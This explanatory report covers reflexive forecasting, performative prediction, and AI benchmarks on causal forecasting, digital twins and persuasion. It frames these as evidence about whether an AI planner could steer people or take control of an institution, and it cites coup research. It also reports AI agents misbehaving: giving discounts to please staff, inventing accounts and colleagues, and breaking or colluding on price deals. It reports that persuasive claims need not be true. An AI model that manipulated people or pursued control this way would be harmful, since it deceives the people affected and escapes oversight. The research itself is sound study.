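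Twenty years before Merton, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded that such effects made economic forecasting impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and would therefore necessarily be wrong.

### When a published forecast can still be right

Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can look for one that their reaction makes true. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it for elections in the same year.

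Suppose that when a pollster publishes a vote share of P for a candidate, the candidate's actual share is 0.30 + 0.5P, because some voters like to back a winner. If the pollster publishes 0.50, the candidate gets 0.55 and the forecast is wrong. To find a forecast that comes true, set the two shares equal:

P = 0.30 + 0.5P, so P = 0.60

If the pollster publishes 0.60, the candidate gets exactly 60% of the vote.

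The general proof requires only that the reaction is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. On a graph of the result against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve starts at or above 0 on the left and ends at or below 1 on the right. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the pollster needs to know how people react and how many of them believe her. If half the voters ignore the poll and vote as they would after a poll of 0.50, the actual share becomes 0.425 + 0.25P. The correct forecast is now about 0.57, and publishing 0.60 produces a result of 0.575. Jordan (1980) argues in *On the predictability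 of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Real reactions to predictions can also be nonlinear. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* reports an experiment in which randomly chosen people were given different levels of public support for three policies, or different probabilities that the policies would pass. The probabilities had no effect on people's own views. Low public support made people less favorable to a policy, but high support didn't make them more favorable.

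When the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a cutoff, there can be no correct forecast. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that students' chances of graduating jump at that point. Suppose the cutoff is 70%, and a student has a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it. If the school predicts less than 70%, she gets help and her actual chance is 80%, but if it predicts 70% or more, she gets no help and her chance is 60%. Every forecast is therefore wrong, although a forecast of 60% is still useful because it gets her the help.

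### Policies that change the rules people follow

Governments encountered the same difficulty when they used statistical models of the economy to choose policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the relations in these models, such as the one between income and spending, reflect rules that people use to make decisions, and that those rules depend on what people expect. When a new policy changes those expectations, people change their rules and the old relation no longer holds. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

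The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose inflation is usually 2%, and unions and employers agree wages on that basis. In the occasional year when prices rise by 4%, wages fall behind, labour becomes cheaper for employers, and unemployment drops from 5% to 4%. An economist measures this relation accurately and advises the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. For a few years unemployment stays low. Then the unions come to expect 4% inflation and negotiate wages to match, so labour is no longer cheaper and unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation remains at 4%.

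Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate a policy. He noticed that forecasters regularly adjusted their models when recent errors were all in the same direction. These adjustments kept the next forecast accurate while the underlying relations drifted. A planner that keeps updating its world model could likewise make excellent short-term predictions and still badly mispredict the effects of a new policy.

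Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested the stability of economic models on American data from 1966 to 1997, a period that included a major change in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. Following Lucas, economists had built models that explicitly included people's expectations of the future. Some of these appeared less stable than simpler models that only extrapolated from the past, and they also fitted the data much worse. Past policy changes may have been too small to matter, or people may revise their expectations less than theory assumes. Estrella and Fuhrer warn, however, that a model that survived past changes may still fail after a new kind of change.

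The Lucas critique is a bigger problem for slow plans than quick ones. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, and in the inflation example the government gets low unemployment until they do. A planner could exploit an old pattern of behaviour for a while in the same way, but can't rely on that delay if the plan needs the pattern to last for years or is so unusual that everyone notices it.

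### Retraining on the reactions one causes

A company whose predictions affect its customers usually copes by retraining its model on new data, but the new model then changes the customers' behaviour again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process converges. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

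Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, is the furthest the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least curvature of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. When γ is large, moving away from the best model quickly makes the score worse.
- The *smoothness*, β, is the fastest that the slope of the loss function can change as the data or the model changes.

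Suppose the company changes its model by a distance d. The data then shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss function by at most βεd. Because the loss function curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best model moves by at most βεd/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this is smaller than d, so each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before, and the process converges on a single stable model. This condition requires people's reactions to the model to be weak compared with how strongly the data determine the best model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails.

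In the election example, if the pollster measures her error by the squared gap between forecast and result, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, and it is 0.5. If she doesn't know the formula, she can use each result as her forecast for the next in a series of similar elections. Starting from a forecast of 0.50, she gets results of 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, halving the distance from 0.60 each time.

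Now suppose that voters turn strongly against whoever is ahead, so that the actual share is 1.35 − 1.5P. The correct forecast is 0.54, but the sensitivity is 1.5. Starting from 0.50, the pollster gets 0.60, 0.45 and 0.675, each further from 0.54 than the last. She could still find the correct forecast by trying values between 0.50 and 0.60, since she has only one number to choose.

Models with many parameters are much harder to adjust by trial and error. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once sensitivity is even slightly above the threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. The proof concerns the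 worst case, and the precision required determines how far above the threshold the difficulty begins.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by having the forecaster retrain on all the data seen so far, keep every model, and pick one at random for each use. For a broad class of loss functions, after enough rounds, almost no single model would have predicted the resulting data better on average. Their proof allows any reaction to the predictions, including jumps. Perdomo had already obtained a similar result in 2025 for yes-or-no outcomes, when predictions affect only the outcome.

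A stable forecaster may still predict very little. In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, an event happens if the forecast is 50% or lower and does not happen if it is higher. Their method ends up forecasting very close to 50%, with a Brier score no better than that of always answering 50%.

Stability can also make a model's mistakes hard to detect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it. If a bank wrongly treats a group of borrowers as bad risks and charges them so much that they default, its records will match its prediction. The bank would discover the mistake only by offering some of them a lower rate. Similarly, an AI agent that had learned about people by dealing with them could have a model that accurately predicts how they respond to its usual conduct but is misleading about anything it hasn't tried.

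### Secret forecasts and unpredictable opponents

A planner that keeps its forecasts secret doesn't have to find one that would remain correct after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished such private forecasts from public ones and treated them as having no influence on events, which is true only until the forecaster acts on them.

People react to actions even when they never see the forecast behind them. A bank's customers see the interest rate but not the predicted risk. If an investor secretly expects a share to rise and buys a large number, her purchases push up the price and may attract other buyers. The Lucas critique and the results on retraining therefore also apply to planners who keep their forecasts secret. Secrecy may delay the reaction, since people can't adapt to a policy they haven't noticed, but it can also make the reaction harder to foresee. The pollster knows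 what the voters have read, while a secret planner has to guess what people suspect, and their suspicions may be wrong.

Even when a planner can predict these reactions perfectly, searching for the best plan can be a bottleneck. A bank that knows exactly how loan applicants will adjust their applications to suit its lending rule still has to find the best rule. For a version of this problem, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

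Unlike customers and voters, opponents may try to be unpredictable. If a footballer tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot left or right, even a clever goalkeeper has only a 50% chance of diving the correct way. Institutions can do the same with random checks. If a tax office audits a random 5% of firms each month, a firm that cheats every month for two years has a probability of 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.29, of never being audited. The firm can't reduce this uncertainty with a better model of the tax office, and searching through more plans would help only if it found a way of cheating that audits don't detect.

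The learning methods behind Farina and Perdomo's proof guarantee that, over many rounds, the learner does nearly as well as the best single fixed choice would have done against the same responses. This holds even against an opponent who sees each choice before responding, but it is a modest guarantee. A goalkeeper could meet it by guessing right about half the time, if always diving left would have done no better. A planner with only one attempt doesn't get even this guarantee, because it applies only over many rounds.

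Many institutions are much more predictable than the tax office in this example. Laws and published procedures oblige officials to respond in set ways, and people who try to behave randomly without a coin or a computer usually fall into patterns. An opponent can randomise only among the responses it has thought of.

### Creating expectations instead of predicting them

Reflexivity can also make planning easier, because a planner may be able to create an expectation that brings about the intended result. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits.

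Suppose three of the nine councillors voting on a leaf-blower ban firmly support it, two firmly oppose it, and the other four want to be on the winning side. If everyone expects the ban to pass, it passes by seven votes to two. If everyone expects it to fail, it fails by six to three. Both forecasts come true if people believe them, so an observer who knows all nine councillors well still can't tell which will happen. The ban's campaigners need to convince the four undecided councillors that it will pass, but they don't need to predict each of those votes separately.

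Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one isn't. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning* what people will do from *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video platform can predict that someone will watch a video and then make that more likely by displaying the video prominently.

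Research on military coups suggests that expectations can matter on a much larger scale. For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Lawfare, he compares three models of a coup. In the first, coups are like battles, and the stronger force should win. In the second, they are like elections, and officers should join the side they prefer. He argues that coups are best understood through the third model, as coordination games in which each officer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. According to a review in Australian Outlook, he finds that success depends on creating an impression of inevitability, because officers don't want to end up on the losing side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of this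 argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows.

This weakens the argument that a plan involving thousands of people needs an accurate model of each of them. If most will follow whichever side they expect to win, a planner can ignore much about them as individuals.

Naunihal Singh's evidence doesn't show that expectations alone decide coups. The review also reports that senior officers' attempts succeed more often, and senior officers probably have more troops and better information as well as more credibility. The records cover only plots that led to an attempt.

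It is hard for a planner to create an expectation secretly, because people have to hear a claim before they can believe it, and the planner's opponents will usually hear it too. The opponents can then try to create the opposite expectation. If the leaf-blower ban's opponents persuade the four undecided councillors that it will fail, its support drops from seven votes to three. A planner that relies on expectations therefore has to predict correctly whom people will believe, though it can be wrong about many other details of their lives.

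## Experiments on predicting the effects of an intervention

AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters at predicting events they do not influence. A planner needs to predict what its own actions would cause, and skill at forecasting outside events may not carry over to this task.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with an American election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer may be yes, because a weak economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might last into 2027. That wouldn't mean a Democratic win harms the economy.

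An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy will be weak by election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 30% of the time if it is healthy. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later, and a healthy one has a 20% chance. The economy is then already weak in 64% of Democratic wins but only 16% of defeats, so the correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are 52% after a win and 28% after a defeat. A donor who changed the election result would leave the chance of a bad economy at exactly 40%. If she mistook the 24-point gap between the forecasts for the election's effect, she would overestimate that effect by the full 24 points.

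### Building causal forecasts out of conditional ones

In this example, a forecaster can find the right answer by making separate forecasts for a weak and a healthy economy. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad 2027 is 70% if the economy is weak on election day and 20% if it is healthy. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system could do the same with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to forecast but take a program little compute. At least one company already sells something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

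The method depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out a war that affects both the vote and the economy, the misleading gap comes back. She also has to leave out anything that the election changes. If a Democratic win affected the economy through business confidence, comparing only cases with equal confidence after the election would hide that effect. To choose correctly, she already has to know roughly what causes what, and a planner with a poor world model lacks that knowledge. The method also needs past cases to compare, and there are none for an action that nobody has tried.

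AI systems have had trouble even with ordinary conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that about a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on questions without a condition, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. At the time of the report, they thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. These were impressions, and the institute was still working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

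### A strategy game that can be replayed

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so real causal forecasts are hard to check. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv instead, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, make discoveries and fight wars. Their test works as follows:

1. Computer-controlled civilizations play against one another until turn 60, and the researchers save the game.
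2. A program turns the saved position into a world report with about 300 lines of tables and events and a series of maps. One report shows, for example, that the Komi civilization has 19 cities and 261 gold.
3. An AI system reads the report and forecasts the state of the game between 30 and 210 turns later. It might have to give the probability that Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
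4. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game and make one change, such as giving a civilization 500 gold or switching its government to a republic. They tell the system about the change and ask for new forecasts.
5. The game continues from the altered copy as well as the original, and the researchers score each forecast against what happens in the matching version.

They also propose continuing each game many times with different random events. If Komi passed 25 cities in 30 of 100 continuations, a forecast of 30% would be exactly right, but its Brier score on any single continuation would be either 0.09 or 0.49. This is future work, and the published scores use one continuation.

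The passive forecasts were not very accurate. Nine AI models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The average worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The models answered questions about the current position almost perfectly, so they weren't simply misreading the report. Merrill and colleagues found on the same benchmark that more capable models can make worse forecasts of quantities.

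In the intervention tests, telling the models about the change moved their forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. This held for all nine models and both changes, but the gains were small, at most about 0.06. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without any change and 0.165 with a meaningless "if" clause added to the question. The score worsened to 0.360 when the researchers switched the government to a republic. The worse score therefore came from difficulty predicting the effects of the change rather than from the conditional wording. The tests used only 11 game worlds in all, and Lee and colleagues call them demonstrations.

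### Real changes and placebos

In *CivWorldBench*, a larger study with the same game, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 475 Freeciv worlds with eleven kinds of change, such as to a civilization's treasury, personality or attitude to its neighbours. They paired each real change with a placebo change that had little or no bearing on the outcome. They measured whether a model predicted the direction of an effect, how accurately it predicted the size, and whether it revised its forecasts more for real changes than for placebos.

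The size measure compares a model's errors with the errors from predicting no effect. If an intervention adds 10 cities, a prediction of 10 scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. A prediction of 25 scores −0.5 because it is off by 15, while predicting no effect is off by only 10.

The table shows some of the results. In every column, 0 is the score of a simple rule or of guessing, and higher is better. The fifth row is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra tools and a manual that combines the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. The last row is an estimate of the score someone could achieve if they knew everything about the game except its future random events.

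| System | Passive forecasts of quantities | Direction of effects | Size of effects | Telling real changes from placebos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

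Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all had negative scores for size, meaning their errors were larger than if they had ignored the changes. They typically moved their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. Even when a model got the direction right, it often predicted more than twice the true effect.

GLM-5.3 and the assisted version of GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good at passive forecasts of quantities, so someone choosing a planner by its forecasting record would have had no reason to prefer either. But they differed greatly in how well they predicted the effects of changes, and only the assisted system could tell a real change from a placebo with any reliability.

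The results with the manual also show that much of the error was reducible. With the same observations of each game, a model that was also given the rules did much better, so missing information about how the game worked limited the others more than randomness did. We would expect this result if world-model fidelity were the bottleneck.

Li and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better plans. An AI player revised its plan with advice from one of four models, and the researchers compared the result with a plan the player had revised alone. They ran each plan four times for 20 turns. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, while advice from Kimi K3, the best passive forecaster of the four, lowered it by 0.66. In one game, the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one. Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake,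 and on its advice the player spent its remaining gold on a single well-placed defender, which saved two cities. The gains follow the advisers' scores for inferring hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization is, though four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. The gains don't follow the advisers' overall scores for predicting the effects of changes, on which Kimi K3 came second and GPT-5.6 Sol last.

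### What a game with fixed rules leaves out

Astral Codex Ten argues that the gap between passive and causal forecasting might be similar in Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. There are reasons to expect the gap to differ between them.

The manual helped because rules that held in 447 worlds also held in the next one. A parliament can change its own rules, sometimes in response to a plan that relied on them, and people's habits may change along with policy (the Lucas critique). Freeciv's computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed programs, so they don't respond to forecasts, seek legal advice or investigate the source of an unexpected gift of 500 gold. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in their game may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

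The researchers also make each change by editing a file, so it always happens. A campaigner who wants to change a councillor's attitude has to find a way to do it, and may fail or change something else as well.

On the other hand, results from Freeciv may underestimate how well AI systems can predict the effects of interventions on people. Language models are trained on far more text about how people respond to taxes, advertisements and requests for money than about what 500 gold does for a civilization in the game. Experiments on real people test whether that training helps.

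### Predicting the results of experiments on people

A randomized experiment measures the effect of an intervention directly. Researchers randomly assign people to receive it or not, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average, and any large difference afterwards is probably due to the intervention. An AI system that predicts this difference before anyone has measured it has made a correct interventional forecast.

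*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message before answering questions and others don't. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each condition, then took the difference between conditions as its predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

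A high correlation means that the model put the effects in roughly the right order. If every predicted effect were five times too large, the correlation would be unchanged, but a planner relying on the predictions would overestimate what each action would achieve. The study also used only group averages of survey responses, so it didn't test whether GPT-4 could predict a particular person's response or what anyone did afterwards.

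### Simulations of particular people

A plan that depends on one official requires predictions about that official. Researchers have tried to make such predictions with *digital twins*, language models that receive detailed information about a real person and answer questions as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, and they repeated the main measures two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person. The table shows how often the simulated answers matched the person's own on a long-running survey of American attitudes, how far the simulated choices in the money games were from the person's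 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and how much the simulations exaggerated the effects in the five experiments.

| Information given to the simulation | Same survey answer | Average error in money games | Typical exaggeration of experimental effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 | 8.2 times |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 | 5.2 times |
| Survey answers on other topics | 69.3% | 0.29 | 5.5 times |
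| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 | 4.9 times |
| *For comparison: always the most common answer, or the average choice* | 59.3% | 0.28 | – |
| *For comparison: the same person two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.21 | – |

An interview clearly helps to predict what someone will say about politics, religion or family, but it didn't help to predict what they would do with money. No version of the simulation predicted those choices meaningfully better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. A planner that relied on such simulations might expect a bribe or a fine to work better than it would.

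Across the five experiments, predicted effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large, so a high correlation again hid large errors. In one experiment, the real participants showed almost no effect, while the simulation based on demographics showed a clear positive effect and the one based on survey answers showed a clear negative one. Five experiments are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

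*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Twins built from this dataset had earlier predicted held-out answers 87% as accurately as the people's own repeated answers did. For a harder test, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, measuring 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

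On a measure where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. A language model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, one that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. More than 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more in predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

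Predictions of group averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. This is compatible with GPT-4's success on survey experiments, because that study measured differences between two conditions. If a simulation overstates everyone's support for a policy by the same amount in both conditions, the error cancels out. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that in cross-national experiments, simulated answers could look realistic even when the effects they predicted were inaccurate. The errors varied with the intervention, the outcome and the wording of the prompt, and some predicted effects went in the wrong direction.

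All of these outcomes are survey answers, choices in small games or stated intentions. An official's decision depends on colleagues, deadlines and career as well as personality. None of these experiments tested whether the twins could predict such a decision.

### Forecasting trials before their results appear

Field experiments, which study behaviour in ordinary settings, are closer to what a planner needs. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments. The predictions were less accurate on subjects like ethnicity and social norms. If an experiment's results were already public, though, they may have been in the model's training data.

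*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests AI models on results first released after their training data end, so the models could not have seen them in training. Economists often register a detailed plan of a trial before running it. Vivalt gave these plans to several models, without web access, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The final sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, almost all of them on randomized trials. A few concern real policies, such as bans on phones in schools.

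GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an error of less than one point. After Vivalt subtracted the sampling noise in the real results where she could, the model's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting no effect every time and 0.0323 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges roughly met that target and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

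This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can make useful interventional forecasts about real people. It also makes the failure in Freeciv harder to interpret, because the models there did worse than a forecast of no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that a new trial of cash payments or job training resembles many described in the models' training data. Vivalt wonders how much is gained from research whose results are so easy to forecast. Another likely reason is that a trial reports the mean effect on a group of people, while each Freeciv prediction concerns one civilization in one game.

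Both explanations limit what the result implies for an ambitious plan. An AI system planning to sell a product or raise turnout could probably predict the average effect of each standard method quite well. But a plan to take control of an institution would consist largely of untested actions aimed at a few people who might resist. The plans in Vivalt's sample were also written by researchers who had already decided which intervention was worth testing and specified how to carry it out. Forecasts based on longer descriptions tended to be more accurate, and a planner has to write the description itself.

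### Conversations that change people's minds

Experiments on persuasion show that AI systems can influence individuals well, despite the poor results of digital twins. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it. They weren't told whether the partner was an AI system or a person.

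The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many points further the AI systems moved them.

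| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

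Another experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

### Why the AI systems won

The evidence suggests that the AI systems outperformed the debaters mainly by saying more, rather than by using a better model of people to choose the argument most likely to move a particular listener. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

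The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under this limit. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The total predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the claims didn't need to be true to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims might raise the chance of hitting one that appeals to the listener. If so, the AI system didn't need a model to predict which of 37 claims would work, because it could try all of them on the listener. This would explain how AI systems can be poor at predicting individuals and good at persuading them. The researchers also mention other explanations, such as listeners taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and they can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

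Feedback is a less convincing explanation for the AI systems' lead over human persuaders. The humans also read each reply before writing the next message, and the slowed-down AI system lost its advantage even though it had the same feedback as the fast one. Feedback may still have made both the humans and the AI systems more persuasive than a fixed leaflet would be, but the experiments didn't test this. Nobody asked the AI systems to predict how far each listener would move, either. Comparing such predictions with the results would directly test how well the systems modeled each person.

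### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These experiments are strong evidence against a broader version of that claim, that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion in general. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems were on average. Typing speed should count as part of a machine's persuasive skill here, though that may seem unfair, because a planner would have the same speed.

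The prediction has not been disproved so far, because few people act against their own interests by changing their view of a policy or giving a few pence to a children's charity. Someone guarding a password or an official deciding whether to break the law has much more to lose, and can end the conversation or ask a colleague. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat with a stranger.

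Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A plan could still succeed if it only needs someone to make one decision immediately after a conversation. Lasting support would require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether these would sustain the effect.

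## What AI agents have done outside simulators

An experiment can test one prediction at a time, but an agent that runs a shop or attacks a computer network has to make many predictions and act on them. When it fails, it may have made a wrong prediction, overlooked a better option or lost track of what it had already done.

### A shop in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built Vending-Bench to test whether language models can perform consistently over long tasks. A model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that agents often did worse as runs went on, even though each sub-task was very simple. The second version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. In a recent competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average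 balance, $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that another competitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office chat system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The table groups some of Claudius's mistakes by their most likely cause.

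| What Claudius did | Likeliest fault |
|---|---|
| Gave discounts and free goods to staff who kept asking | Misjudged people, or put pleasing them first |
| Let an offer of $100 pass for drinks that cost $15 online | Poor choice between options |
| Kept charging $3 for a cola that was free in the fridge next to it, after a customer had pointed this out | Poor choice between known options |
| Sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without research | Didn't look up a fact it needed |
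| Told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Lost track of the real state of the business |
| Discussed restocking with a colleague who didn't exist | Lost track of the real state of the business |

Hardly any of these mistakes came from failing to predict far ahead. Claudius could have looked up the cost of a cube before quoting a price, and it already had the information about the free cola.

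Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave the discounts because Claude's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. Claudius may have predicted that a discount would lose money and given it anyway. Its world model would then have been adequate, and the fault would lie in how it scored its options rather than in how it judged people. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. This suggests that it understood the problem, although its willingness to agree could also explain its response to the employee.

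Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, in which the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius, the agent running the shop, check prices and delivery times before quoting them. New software also showed Claudius what it had paid for each item and let it collect payment before ordering. These tools gave it better information about the present without requiring it to predict further ahead. The newer models may also have predicted better, but Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools without testing each separately. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which made the shop easier to run.

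Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both the new agent and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and they shared many of the same blind spots.

Claudius still did badly with people who set out to fool it. An employee offered it a contract for a large quantity of onions at a price fixed months in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that American law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive.

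A rule such as "check the cost first" works with almost any ordinary customer, so the agent doesn't need to predict each one. But someone trying to trick the agent will look for a case its rules don't cover. A campaign to change a government's policy would encounter more such people than an office snack shop usually does.

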